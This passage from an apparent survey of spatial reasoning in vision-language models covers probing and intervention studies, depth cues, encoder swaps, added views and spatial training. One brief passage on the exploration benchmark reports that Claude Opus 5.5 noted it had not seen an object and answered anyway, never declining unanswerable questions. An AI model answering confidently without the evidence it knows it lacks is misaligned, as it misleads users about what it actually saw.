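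Finally, the researchers checked whether the information needed for the colour counts reaches the language model. A probe trained on the same 800 objects extracted the complete counts from Qwen3.5-27B's image tokens for 65.0% of the test objects, while the model, before any training on the task, answered correctly for 3.0%. The probe had the advantage of training, but when the researchers trained the model's language model on the same objects and left the vision encoder and connector unchanged, the model reached 68.6%. The image tokens therefore contained enough information for most of the counts, but the model failed to turn it into correct answers before training.

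## Information a model holds and information it uses

When a VLM answers a spatial question wrongly, the fact it needed may be missing from its internal representations, or it may be present but have too little effect on the answer. The block-counting study found the second problem, since a probe could extract most of the colour counts that the model got wrong. Dan found a similar mismatch for depth in two small open models. The difference matters because a better vision encoder can't fix a failure to use what the encoder already supplies.

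### How a probe works

To build a probe, researchers run a model on pictures for which they know the right answer and record the internal numbers at one point in the model. They then fit a weight for each number so that the weighted sum predicts the answer. For a fact with two possible values, such as which of objects A and B is nearer, the usual method is logistic regression:

probability that A is nearer = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

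Here h is the list of recorded numbers, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The term w·h is the sum of the recorded numbers, each multiplied by its weight. The researchers fit the probe by finding the weights that make the right answers as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights to discourage it from memorising the training pictures. They then test the probe on new pictures.

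A probe's high accuracy shows that a weighted sum of the model's activations is enough to predict a fact, but not which property of the picture that sum tracks. If the nearer object is also lower in every picture, a probe can score 100% by extracting only height in the frame. Researchers can prevent this by balancing the cue, as Dan did in CueClash.

Low accuracy doesn't prove that the information is absent. Suppose A is nearer when two of the numbers have the same sign, and farther when they don't. The two numbers then determine the answer, but no weighted sum of them can predict it reliably.

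Even a perfectly accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the fact. The probe learned from the right answers which numbers to combine, and the model's later layers may not use that combination. For example, a probe could probably detect from the model's internal numbers whether a photograph is black and white, but that information may have no effect when the model judges which chair is nearer.

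An intervention tests more directly whether a model uses the information. Researchers change some of the model's activations partway through a run, let the rest of the model work as usual, and check whether the answer changes. They can copy in activations from a run on another picture or add a direction that a probe has found. Any large change can disrupt a model, so they compare the effect with that of a random change of the same size.

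### Depth order when the 2-D cues mislead

In October 2026, Zou and Marttinen applied both methods to depth order in VLMs from five families. Their rendered pictures show a room with two simple solids, one at least 1 m farther from the camera than the other. They set each solid's distance, apparent size and height in the frame separately, so solids could float above the floor. Each of the four sets has 500 pictures.

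| Set | The nearer object is | Qwen3-VL-8B (%) | LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Larger and lower in the picture | 94.4 | 98.6 |
| Size conflict | Smaller, at about the same height | 50.2 | 42.0 |
| Height conflict | Higher, and about the same size | 42.8 | 7.4 |
| Balanced | Equally often larger or smaller, and higher or lower | – | – |

LLaVA-OneVision chose the lower object in more than nine out of ten height conflicts. Height misled 8 of the 11 models more than size did.

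Zou and Marttinen built their probe in four steps.

1. Find the image tokens that cover each object and average them, which gives one list of numbers per object, c_A and c_B.
2. Subtract one list from the other: d = c_A − c_B. This removes whatever the two objects have in common, such as the general brightness of the room.
3. Fit a logistic probe to these differences on the balanced pictures, where neither size nor height predicts which object is nearer.
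4. Turn the probe's weights into a direction v of length 1 and calculate z = v·d. If z is positive, the readout is that A is nearer, and if it is negative, B.

Two numbers are enough to show the calculation, though real token lists contain thousands. If c_A = (2.0, 1.0), c_B = (0.5, 1.2) and v = (0.8, 0.6), then d = (1.5, −0.2) and z = 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 1.08, so A is nearer.

For Qwen3-VL-8B, this readout was right for 99.0% of the height conflicts, while the model's own answers were right for 42.8%.

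Several checks suggest that the readout depends on the picture. On photographs with height conflicts, its accuracy fell from 82.6% to 40.3% when Zou and Marttinen replaced the photograph with a plain grey one, and to 40% when they used the wrong photograph. The probe was also right for 84.4% of photographed pairs whose combination of object types was absent from its training data, almost the same as its overall 84.5%, so it had not just learned that cups tend to be nearer than sofas.

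However, the rendered room contains fog and a light at the camera, so distant objects look hazier and probably dimmer. A probe trained on these images can learn to use the haze as a depth cue, but the model has not been trained to do so in this room. The 99.0% result therefore shows that the model's activations contain good evidence of depth order, but not that the model has computed the order. The lower figures for photographs are more relevant to ordinary use.

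### Strengthening the depth signal

Zou and Marttinen then tested whether the depth signal could change the model's answers. Their write-back adds a multiple of v to every token of the object that the readout marks as nearer and subtracts it from every token of the other object. In the example above, adding 0.5 × v to A's tokens and subtracting it from B's raises z from 1.08 to 2.08. The write-back doesn't use the correct answers for the test pictures or change the model's weights.

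| Right answers before / after (%) | Size conflict | Height conflict | Consistent | Photographs with height conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.2 / 90.8 | 42.8 / 71.4 | 94.4 / 99.6 | 75.0 / 80.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 34.6 / 85.0 | 45.0 / 84.4 | 97.2 / 100.0 | 69.4 / 77.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 42.0 / 83.6 | 7.4 / 47.0 | 98.6 / 96.8 | 46.5 / 61.8 |
| InternVL3-38B | 39.0 / 44.8 | 24.2 / 32.2 | 98.4 / 97.8 | 63.2 / 63.2 |
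| Gemma-4-12B | 43.2 / 51.8 | 34.0 / 37.6 | 98.4 / 96.8 | 39.6 / 38.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 32.6 / 53.4 | 46.8 / 57.0 | 94.6 / 98.6 | 52.8 / 47.2 |

In Qwen3-VL-8B's height conflicts, the write-back closed about half the gap between the model's answers and the probe's readout. Random directions left accuracy at 41.5%, and reversing the direction pushed the answers the other way. The depth direction can therefore influence this model's answers.

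The result doesn't show that the unedited model was close to the right answer. The probe selects which object to push forward, and it was trained on correct depth orders. The push is also large. On the rendered pictures, its magnitude matches that of the average token's entire vector, so it may create internal states that never occur when the model processes a real picture.

The write-back had little effect on Gemma-4-12B, although a probe could extract the depth order from that model too. On photographs, it lowered Gemma's accuracy from 85.2% to 78.4% even when the cues were correct. Most of the new errors occurred where the readout had correctly identified the nearer object. A direction that predicts the depth order well may therefore have little useful influence on the model's answers.

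The effects on photographs were also smaller for the models that did respond. Qwen3-VL-8B's gain on photographs comes from a net 8 of 144 pairs. There was less to correct because the unedited model's answers already followed the readout fairly closely on photographs, but only weakly on the rendered pictures. Some of the gap between 99.0% and 42.8% may therefore be due to how unusual the rendered pictures are.

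### How the order of objects reaches the answer

Cui and colleagues used probes to recover the order of objects, even from tokens in the empty background. They also used interventions to test whether that information affects the model's answer. Their main experiments used Qwen2-VL-7B, and four other models gave similar results.

Suppose a picture shows a red square on the left, a green one in the middle and a blue one on the right, and the model is asked which colour is to the left of green. The researchers replaced the red square's tokens with those of a red square on the right of another picture, and the blue square's tokens with those of a blue square on the left. This kept the colours where they were but swapped the information about position. When they replaced only the squares' tokens, the answer didn't reliably change. When they also replaced the strip of background around each square,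 the answer switched from red to blue, which shows that the background affects the answer.

The researchers then replaced the model's internal values at the last position of the question, where the model prepares its answer, with values from a run on a different picture and question. Replacing them at the first 20 layers had no effect. Replacing them at the next three layers made the model select the square at the location of the other run's answer, but report the colour that square had in the original picture. Replacing them at the last five layers made it report the other run's colour. The model evidently selects a location first and then retrieves the colour.

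The language model can also work out the order when the encoder's information is missing. Cui and colleagues replaced each square's tokens with those of a square alone in the middle of a picture, and the background tokens with those of an empty picture. Accuracy dropped but stayed above the chance level of 33%, and the language model formed its own representation of the order in its middle layers. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, by Takishita, Gala and colleagues, investigates similar compensation in identifying objects rather than locating them.

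On ordinary photographs, strengthening the order information in all the image tokens raised Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy from 60% to 82% and Gemma-3-4B's from 53% to 72%. Using random directions instead raised accuracy to 65% and 57%. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because Cui and colleagues allowed a different strength for each photograph. The figures imply that almost no right answers became wrong, which would be unlikely with one fixed strength. The researchers also report that the gains persist when they choose the strength on one set of photographs and test it on another.

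S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, also found influential tokens outside the object in question. They began with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text and whose encoder many VLMs use. They added noise to the picture, restored one token's original numbers at one layer and measured how much of the lost score came back:

influence = (score after restoring − noisy score) / (original score − noisy score)

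Across 100 samples, the correlation between a token's influence and its overlap with the object was only 0.062. It was similarly low in larger models, including LLaVA and DeepSeek-VL.

Their measure of overlap makes this harder to interpret. It divides the area that a patch shares with the box around the object by the total area the two cover, so a patch inside a large object still gets a low value. One of their examples of a poorly placed token has an influence of 0.718 and an overlap of 0.049, which is the overlap a patch would have if it were entirely inside a box about 20 times its size. Other influential tokens had no overlap, which is better evidence that models draw on the surroundings. The intervention by Cui and colleagues is even stronger evidence, because it shows what kind of information the background tokens contribute.

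### When a position affects the answer

To study timing, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, asked ten open models which quarter of a photograph an object was in, giving four options. For each quarter, they averaged the model's activations at the word that names the object. Subtracting one average from another gave a direction, such as from "top left" to "bottom right". Adding a multiple of that direction to the activations should push the model's answer from the first option to the second.

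In the first few layers, pushing in this direction had almost no effect, even though earlier research had found positions encoded there. The largest effects came later, mostly between layers 8 and 16 in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. The effect was largest in Janus-Pro-7B, where the push moved the answer to the intended option 32.5 percentage points more often than a random push did. A probe of the early layers would therefore find the position before the position could influence the answer in this way.

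The effect also depended on the prompt. When Wang and Xu added "Let's think step by step", it almost disappeared in eight of the ten models. When they asked the model to describe where it saw the object, the effect returned in all ten. They conclude that verbal reasoning can prevent a model from using an encoded position to answer.

Step-by-step prompts may delay the influence of position more than they block it. Wang and Xu measured the scores of the four answer letters immediately after the prompt, but a model told to think step by step normally writes its reasoning first. In a follow-up with three models, they let each one write its reasoning and repeated the intervention just before the answer letter. The intervention raised the intended letter's score in all three.

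A change in the letter scores doesn't always change the finished answer either. With the "describe where you see it" prompt, the push moved Janus-Pro-7B's preferred letter 40.3 percentage points more often than a random push did. But steering didn't change the model's accuracy when it wrote a full answer.

### Whether the encoder or the language model is at fault

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, June 2025) had suggested before these studies that language models underuse good visual information. It compared VLMs with their own vision encoders on six visual tasks, such as finding the point in a second picture that corresponds to a marked point in the first. The VLMs often scored close to chance on tasks that the encoders' output was good enough to solve.

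Fu and colleagues tested several explanations. Probes at every layer of the language model were about as accurate as the encoder alone, which suggests that visual information does not degrade on its way through. Optimising the prompt helped only a little, so the wording of the questions was probably not the main problem. Fu and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck is the language model's ability to interpret the visual information it receives. Liu (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, reached a similar conclusion after masking images to highlight the regions that the deeper layers attended to, which raised the accuracy of several model families without training.

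*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) qualifies the finding that visual information survives at every layer. It tested how well image tokens could be used to separate objects from their surroundings, and found that this information increased over the first two-thirds of the language model and then dropped steeply. The image tokens may therefore have lost some of it by the last layers, although the model may already have copied what it needs to the answer position by then.

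Results so far suggest that the cause depends on which spatial fact is involved. For depth order, Zou and Marttinen's probe scored 74.0% on Qwen3-VL-8B's encoder output and 99.7% on the tokens that enter the language model. The connector between the two can't add information about the picture, so it must have put existing information into a form that a linear probe can extract. Qwen3-VL-8B's language model therefore receives the depth information it needs. In Gemma-4-12B, the probe scored only 66.0% on the tokens entering the language model, but its score was nearly perfect after the language model's first layer.

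Rotation looks more like a weakness of the encoder, because the probes in the *Sophon* study often got the direction of a rotation wrong. If the encoder doesn't capture the direction, the language model can't use it. However, a more flexible probe might have found information that these probes missed.

### What changing the encoder does

The strongest way to test the encoder's role is to replace it and keep everything else the same. Alam, Murali and colleagues did this in *Spatial Reasoning is Not a Free Lunch* (March 2026). They trained versions of LLaVA-1.5 with CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2 as the encoder, using the same language model and training procedure each time. CLIP and SigLIP learn mainly by matching whole pictures to captions, while AIMv2 also learns by predicting parts of the picture.

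Alam and colleagues argue that the choice of encoder matters most for spatial performance and that AIMv2 improves it most consistently, but their results are less clear.

| Accuracy (%) | CLIP | SigLIP | SigLIP2 | AIMv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench, 2-D questions | 49.0 | 41.2 | 44.2 | 46.6 |
| MMVP (small visual differences) | 57.7 | 43.3 | 42.7 | 51.3 |
| TopViewRS (maps from above) | 38.4 | 34.9 | 37.1 | 33.9 |
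| VSR (spatial statements) | 55.8 | 54.9 | 52.7 | 56.2 |
| CountBenchQA (counting) | 46.8 | 58.1 | 53.2 | 73.9 |

CLIP leads on both CV-Bench and TopViewRS in the paper's table, although according to the paper's text, AIMv2 scored best among the LLaVA versions on CV-Bench and SigLIP2 scored best on TopViewRS. AIMv2's only large advantage over CLIP is in counting. Counting is an important ability, but an advantage in it isn't evidence that the encoder determines how well a model judges where things are.

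Alam and colleagues also gave each version two-dimensional position codes when it combined the picture with the text. Scores rose in 11 of the 28 comparisons and fell in 17. All four versions improved on VSR but got worse at counting and at reading top-down maps. If the loss of rows and columns were the main problem, the codes should have helped more widely.

The study shows that the encoder affects the results, but the language model could still be underusing the information it receives. Changing the encoder also changes the form of that information, and the same language model may use some forms better than others. Alam and colleagues didn't probe the models and left the question of where spatial information gets lost to future work. They also tested only 2-D relations, so their results don't cover the depth conflicts in Zou and Marttinen's study.

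### When a probe and an intervention both mislead

A different objection is that probes and interventions can overstate what a model sees. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this with questions about where one object lies relative to another from the camera's viewpoint. Each question offered two opposite answers, so guessing would score 50%. They compared the model's answers when it was given the real picture with its answers when it was given a plain grey image of the same size.

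| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (%) | Probe | Answers, real picture | Answers, grey picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 84.9 | 82.4 | 49.4 |
| Above or below | 94.1 | 58.5 | 59.6 |
| In front or behind | 77.2 | 31.4 | 45.1 |

For left and right, the model's answers clearly depend on the picture. For above and below, the probe is most accurate, but the model does equally well when a grey picture replaces the real one. Strengthening the "above or below" signal raised the model's accuracy by 20.5 points with the real picture (from 58.5% to 79%) and by 19.1 points with the grey one, so it mostly strengthened something unrelated to the picture. The gain with the real picture alone would normally count as evidence that the model had the information and failed to use it.

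Liao and colleagues attribute both the probe's success and the gain to a habit of answering "above". This can't fully explain the probe's score, because a habit that is the same for every question gives a probe no information about which objects are above and which are below, and always choosing the more common answer would score only 69%. The names of the objects may help, because a lamp is more often above a table than below it. The model's score of 70.3% on grey pictures, with "above" and "below" counted equally, fits this explanation. The probe may also have extracted information from the picture that the model doesn't use in its answers, which would be a case of underuse. Testing the probe itself on grey pictures would help to separate these explanations.

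Zou and Marttinen did test their depth readout this way, and its accuracy dropped sharply. A fixed preference for one answer also can't explain their gains, because the direction of their push depends on the readout's result for each picture. This objection is therefore weaker against their results than against most others.

On "in front or behind", the model scores below chance with the picture and close to chance without it, so Liao and colleagues conclude that it perceives depth but gives the opposite answer. They found the same pattern in most of the 14 models they tested. In the InternVL3 family, accuracy fell from 38.1% to 28.2% as the models grew from 2 to 14 billion parameters. The recent Qwen3-VL-8B had the lowest score of any model, 22.4%.

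The benchmark would produce these results if its answer key defined "front" in the opposite way to the models. A model that judged depth well would then score badly, and better models would score worse. Liao and colleagues also suspect a conflict of conventions. Rewording the question as "closer or farther" didn't help, but it wouldn't if the key were reversed. On another benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered 72.8% of questions about which object is closer to the camera, compared with 56.6% when given a grey picture. The inversion is therefore not a general failure to judge depth, and it doesn't conflict with Zou and Marttinen's findings.

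The two studies also appear to conflict over how much directional information the image tokens hold. Liao and colleagues found little, with probes scoring 59–67%, and argue that the language model assembles it later. Zou and Marttinen's probe was almost perfect on image tokens. Part of the reason may be that Liao and colleagues averaged all of a picture's tokens together, which mixes the two objects and discards most of the information about which is which. Zou and Marttinen averaged each object's tokens separately and compared the two. A probe's low score can therefore reflect how the researchers combined the tokens.

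### Models that outsiders cannot probe

All these probes and interventions require access to a model's internal numbers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't give outside researchers that access for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon, so only the companies could run such tests. The largest model Zou and Marttinen tested has 38 billion parameters.

The leading models may not fail for the same reasons as open models. Three commercial models were able to ignore misleading height in Dan's pedestal scenes, while several open models did badly on Zou and Marttinen's height conflicts. The two sets of pictures differ, but the commercial models may make better use of depth information.

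Outsiders can still test closed models through their answers. Liao and colleagues' grey-picture comparison needs no internal access. Supplying an intermediate fact, as Dan did with ground coordinates, can show which step a model struggles with. Neither test can show whether the model already held the missing fact internally.

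## What reasoning effort, added views, depth data and training repair

A remedy can help show why a model failed. If a model answers correctly once it has another view of a room, it probably lacked information that the view supplied. This inference is weaker when the remedy nearly states the answer, because that would help whatever the cause was.

### More reasoning

Extra reasoning adds no information about the scene, so it can help only if the model already has the facts but fails to combine them. Some strong models seem to fail this way. GPT-5.2, for example, did far better on SpatialTunnel's misleading pictures when it reasoned first. In CueClash, however, high reasoning effort only slightly narrowed the overall shortcut gaps that Dan measured.

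In other cases, more reasoning lowers accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (Kancheti and Balasubramanian, 2026) tested 17 models on 13 spatial benchmarks and found that prompting them to reason step by step consistently made them worse. *When Depth Is Better Told Than Shown* (Vo, Dao and colleagues, 2026) found a small drop for Qwen3-VL-8B, from 69.3% to 66.3% on EmbSpatial-Bench. The block-counting study described earlier, *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), found a much larger drop when models counted all the blocks. The last two results come from open models, so they don't show that GPT-6 Astra gets worse when it reasons for longer.

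One possible cause is that a model starts to reason from its own written description, which is less precise than the picture. *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026) tested a way to keep the reasoning connected to the picture by training Gemma3-4B to mark a point or a box for each object it reasons about. On two counting and four spatial benchmarks, the trained model did better than both the original model and a version that reasoned without marks. On the spatial benchmarks, it matched or beat the much larger Gemma3-27B. The content of a model's written reasoning may therefore matter more than its length.

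### Cropping, drawing and code

Cropping and zooming supply detail but not depth, as the tool experiment in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* showed.

A higher score after training with such tools doesn't prove that the model lacked detail before. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) cites several studies in which most of the improvement came from the model's own ability, not from the pictures the tools returned. The training data may be part of the cause. According to *S1-VL* (2026), it often contains redundant operations and uninformative pictures, so a model can learn to call a tool without using the result.

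Some models can draw a new picture as part of their reasoning, but they tend to ignore that picture as well. *How and What to Imagine?* (2026) describes a training method that encourages the model to use its drawing by hiding parts of one input picture while it answers, but not while it draws. The researchers compared overhead maps, panoramas and drawings of matching points. Among models trained on synthetic scenes, those that combined panoramas with this method did best on five benchmarks of real scenes.

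Code can make measurements that are hard to express in words. *Self-Evolving Code-with-Image Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes tools such as cropping, whose results the model still has to interpret, from programs that calculate the answer from the pixels. The SpatialClaw agent uses external tools to reconstruct the scene and outline objects. Fu and colleagues report that it scored 57.0% on MindCube-Tiny with Qwen3.5-4B as its model, compared with 46.3% for the model alone. It took almost two minutes per question.

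### Depth as an image and as a sentence

In July 2026, Vo and colleagues tested whether VLMs judge depth badly because they lack depth information or because they can't use it. Their main model was Qwen3-VL-8B.

They first trained a linear probe to predict the depth at each image patch. Its average error was 0.074 at the first layer of the language model and 0.907 at the last, about 12 times as large. A more flexible probe had an error of only 0.074 at the last layer, so the depth information was still there, but in a form that no weighted sum could extract.

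Vo and colleagues conclude that depth becomes hard for the model to use, but the model may already have copied what it needs by the last layer, as with the object information discussed earlier. The size of the increase is also suspect. If the depths run from 0 to 1, always guessing 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.5, so the linear probe would have done worse than that.

Vo and colleagues next injected depth into the model by passing a depth map from a sensor through a CLIP encoder, converting the output into the form of Qwen3-VL's image tokens and writing it into the first layer of the language model. Accuracy on 5,669 pairs of regions in indoor photographs from the NYU Depth V2 dataset rose from 75.5% to 88.6%, so the language model can use depth that it receives in this form. They also argue that the injection wouldn't have helped if the model had failed to perceive depth, but supplying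 the true depths would help whether or not it had.

Depth information can also help when it is given as an image. When the researchers replaced the photograph with the sensor's depth map, accuracy rose to 89.8%, slightly higher than with the injection. But on CV-Bench, replacing the photograph with a depth map estimated by software lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 70.1%. The quality of the map may explain much of this difference, and an estimated map also lacks the colours and textures that help a model find the named objects.

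A fairer comparison keeps the photograph and adds something to it.

| Added to the photograph (Qwen3-VL-8B) | EmbSpatial-Bench (%) | CV-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.3 | 92.8 |
| Estimated depth map as a second picture | 69.4 | 92.1 |
| Each object's estimated depth as a number | 53.8 | 83.9 |
| Captions of the scene by depth layer (ByDeWay) | 73.0 | 93.5 |
| One sentence giving the depth order | 73.9 | 93.7 |

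The last row is Vo and colleagues' own method, Depth-Ordinal Prompting, which has four steps.

1. A specialised model estimates the depth of every pixel.
2. The software averages the estimates inside the box around each object in the question.
3. It compares the averages to find which object is nearer or farther.
4. It adds one sentence to the question, such as "the chair appears closer than the table".

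The second picture made almost no difference on these two benchmarks, but in a test of image captions it raised the share that mentioned an absent object from 11.2% to 40.0%. The depth numbers did worst in the table, so text isn't better than an image in general. They may have done badly because larger values meant closer in this study, and a model that read them as distances would reverse the order. In CueClash, camera depths given as numbers helped.

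The sentence helps mainly because it gives the model the result of the comparison, which on many questions is the answer. On the NYU pairs, the six models that Vo and colleagues tested scored between 41% and 76% without the sentence and between 95% and 97% with it. The scores with the sentence are so similar that they probably reflect the depth software's accuracy more than the VLMs' ability.

The models don't always copy the sentence. Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered 84.4% of the CV-Bench questions for which the sentence was wrong. On BLINK's marked points, however, the sentence was right only 58% of the time, and it lowered the model's accuracy from 80.7% to about 58%, the score copying would produce. If the model had relied on the sentence only when it was right, it would have scored 83.7% on EmbSpatial-Bench instead of 73.9%.

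### Measurements turned into a report

A VLM can also use information from other vision encoders. In *Parsing Visual Latents for Multimodal Spatial Reasoning*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used CLIP, DINOv3 (which matches similar regions) and VGGT (which relates several views of a scene). They gave the encoders' output to five VLMs in two ways.

In the first, drawing the raw numbers as a greyscale picture changed average accuracy by between −3.0 and +0.1 points. The picture is a table of patches and numbers that would mean nothing to a person either, so the result is weak evidence about images in general.

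In the second, called LatentParse, the VLM first writes a short report without seeing the photographs. To do this, it runs tools on the encoders' output, for example to locate an object or measure how far the contents shift between two photographs. It then answers from the photographs and the report. Average accuracy rose for all five VLMs, but only by 0.7 to 2.4 points.

The gains depend strongly on the type of question. On MMSI-Bench, Qwen3.8-27B's overall accuracy rose from 34.4% to 39.5%. Its accuracy on camera questions rose from 31.4% to 50.6%, but its accuracy on multi-step questions fell by 9.7 points. With output from the wrong scene, it scored 33.3% overall, so the content of the report matters. But with random noise it scored 36.6%. Some of the benchmark's questions, 68 in all, offer an option such as "cannot be determined", which an inconclusive report would support. When these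 were excluded, the overall gain was no longer significant, though the gain on camera questions remained.

Part of that gain may come from a rule in the analyst's instructions that the camera moved right if the contents of the picture shifted left. The loss on multi-step questions is more clearly due to the analyst not seeing the photographs. When Yang and colleagues let it see them too, accuracy on those questions recovered from 26.3% to 34.8%.

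### A view from a new position

A model that fails because no picture shows the relation in question should do better when given one that does. *Seek-and-View Reasoning for Multi-View Spatial Understanding* tests this with a method called Vantage. Software reconstructs the scene from the pictures and describes in words how the cameras relate. The VLM analyses the question, picks one picture and chooses a camera move, such as turning right by 60°. The software then redraws the scene from the new viewpoint, leaving blank whatever no camera saw, and the VLM answers using the old and new pictures and its notes.

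Vantage raised the accuracy of six VLMs by an average of 8.2 points across six benchmarks. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 47.0% to 59.0%. Two other methods that give the VLM 3-D tools lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy from 59.2% to 51.3% (pySpatial) and 56.3% (Think3D), so adding a 3-D reconstruction doesn't always help.

The researchers also tested parts of Vantage separately, which shows how much the new view contributes.

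| Accuracy on MindCube-Tiny (%) | Pictures only | With camera relations | Full method | Full method, random camera move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 26.0 | 44.8 | 49.0 | 48.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 31.3 | 41.3 | 46.0 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 63.0 | 82.4 | 85.5 | 84.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53.5 | 63.4 | 76.1 | 72.0 |

For the three Qwen models, the description of the camera positions accounts for 68–86% of the gain, and a random camera move helps almost as much as a chosen one. Only Gemma-4-31B benefits much from choosing its view. The Qwen models' main difficulty was therefore working out where the cameras were. Camera data also helped GPT-6 Astra Pro detect moved objects in *Same Space or Not*.

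The description can nearly give the answer. BLINK's multi-view questions depend on how the cameras relate to each other, and Gemma-4-31B's score on them rose from 36.1% to 100%. A smaller gain on MMSI-Bench, from 36.8% to 42.2%, better indicates how much the method helps with other questions.

### Choosing where to look

A robot or a wearable assistant has to find the useful views itself. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking in Space*, tested whether models can do this in November with 994 questions about 72 real indoor scenes. A model starts from one photograph and can take up to 40 steps, receiving a new photograph and its position after each move. It keeps the first photograph and the latest eight, plus a written record of its moves.

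The researchers compared the pictures each model collected through its own exploration with pictures from a random walk and from the shortest route that shows everything needed.

| Score (%) | No pictures | Random walk | Own exploration | Ideal route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.1 | 70.1 | 74.0 | 85.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.1 | 61.8 | 68.7 | 89.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 44.2 | 61.4 | 55.1 | 86.9 |
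| Qwen3.8-27B | 42.1 | 56.9 | 31.2 | 73.4 |
| SenseNova-SI-1.2-8B (spatially specialised) | 34.9 | 33.2 | 22.7 | 34.1 |

People scored 82.5% on the ideal route without the position data that the models had. The strongest models can evidently answer most of these questions when they are given the right pictures, but they lose 12 to 32 points when they have to collect the pictures themselves.

Much of that loss comes from limited memory. A model given the random walk sees all the pictures at once, while a model that explores has only the latest few. When Liu and colleagues limited the random walk to the same few pictures, GPT-6.1 Sol's lead over the random walk grew from 7 to 26 points, and Terra went from 6 points behind to 17 ahead. Terra scored 78% when the evidence was still among its pictures and 26% when it had seen the evidence but no longer had the picture. Opus dropped only from 87%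 to 83%.

Opus's high score also comes partly from guessing. The researchers made some questions unanswerable by removing the relevant object, and Opus never declined one of these while exploring. In 37% of its episodes, it noted that it hadn't seen an object and answered anyway. The scoring encourages guessing because declining an answerable question earns nothing.

Better exploration wouldn't help the small, spatially specialised models, because none of them scored more than one point higher with pictures from the ideal route than with no pictures. Model size may be part of the reason, since some small general models also gained nothing, though others gained four to six points.

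### Training on spatial questions

Probes by Fu and colleagues found that models barely combine separate views into one scene. Their training method, S-Mind, is meant to fix this. It adds a few tokens after the pictures and trains the model to encode in them the 3-D position of every image patch and the position of every camera. When the model's reasoning moves to a new viewpoint, the model produces these tokens again and is trained to make them encode the same scene as seen from there.

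The table compares S-Mind with reinforcement learning that rewards right answers but doesn't train the 3-D tokens. Both used questions from the same sources, which include MindCube and SPAR but not BLINK or ViewSpatial-Bench.

| Accuracy (%) | MindCube-Tiny | SPAR-Bench | BLINK | ViewSpatial-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 46.3 | 46.2 | 68.3 | 41.6 |
| After ordinary training | 76.8 | 67.5 | 68.3 | 47.8 |
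| After S-Mind training | 88.0 | 71.0 | 78.0 | 54.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 84.2 | 70.2 | 83.0 | 57.0 |

Ordinary training added an average of 26 points on the two benchmarks that matched the training data and 3 points on the other two. S-Mind added 33 points on the matched benchmarks and 11 on the others, so its gains carried over better to unmatched tasks, though they were still much larger on matched ones.

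After S-Mind training, a probe could place 65% of the points from the later pictures, compared with at most 16% after other training. That alone proves little, because S-Mind trains the model on almost the same task as the probe. Fu and colleagues got stronger evidence by replacing the tokens for the new viewpoint with those for the original one, which changed 9.1% of the answers, compared with 1.6% for a random change of the same size. Removing all the extra tokens lowered the average score only from 72.8% to 70.5%, so most of the improvement comes from the rest of the model.

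Other studies also locate the effect of training in the language model. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* reports a test that swapped parts between Qwen2.5-VL-3B and SpatialLadder, a spatially trained version of it. The trained language model with the original encoder kept the whole gain. The trained encoder with the original language model did worse than the untrained model, though possibly only because the two parts no longer fitted together. Gazak and colleagues undid the training in one group of language-model layers, which returned all four of their models to their original accuracy. Cao and colleagues achieved their gains on edited rooms without changing the encoder. These results support the view that language models underuse what the encoder supplies.

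### Which gains carry over

The benefits of specialised spatial training can transfer unevenly. A SenseNova-SI model built on InternVL3-8B scored 93.2% on MindCube-Tiny, compared with 36.8% for InternVL3-8B. It also scored higher on the MMSI-Bench questions in the same study (45.2% against 28.4%), but lower on SpinBench questions about moving and turning objects (43.0% against 48.9%).

More training data doesn't reliably bring larger gains on other benchmarks. Gazak and colleagues trained a Qwen model on their point patterns, and its score on BLINK's spatial questions rose by 4.4 points after 1,000 examples but fell back after 5,000. In *Reconstruction as Spatial Evaluation*, training on up to 50,000 examples raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score on the study's own test from 24.4% to 37.2%, but most of the gains on other benchmarks had appeared by 10,000.

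The variety of the data seems to matter more. The survey *Towards a Data-Centric Understanding of Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which training only on viewpoint changes did little for less related tasks or even worsened performance on them, while training on the whole dataset improved results on every outside test. *MultihopSpatial* (2026) reports gains on five outside benchmarks after training on questions that combine several spatial conditions.

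Training can also damage other abilities. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) found that retraining a whole model on viewpoint questions reduced its general ability, while retraining only 32 of its attention heads did not. Retraining those heads used only text, but it also improved scores on SpinBench, which uses pictures.

Accurate facts about the scene have the broadest effect, since camera positions and depth order helped models of different families and sizes without any training. They help only with questions that depend on those facts, and wrong facts make results worse. Training produces the largest gains, mostly on tasks like those in the training data, although S-Mind and more varied data extend the gains somewhat to other tasks. Cropping helps when a detail is too small to see. More reasoning has the least predictable effect, so anyone relying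 on it should first check that it raises accuracy on their own kind of question.

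## How a judge's spatial errors change its verdicts

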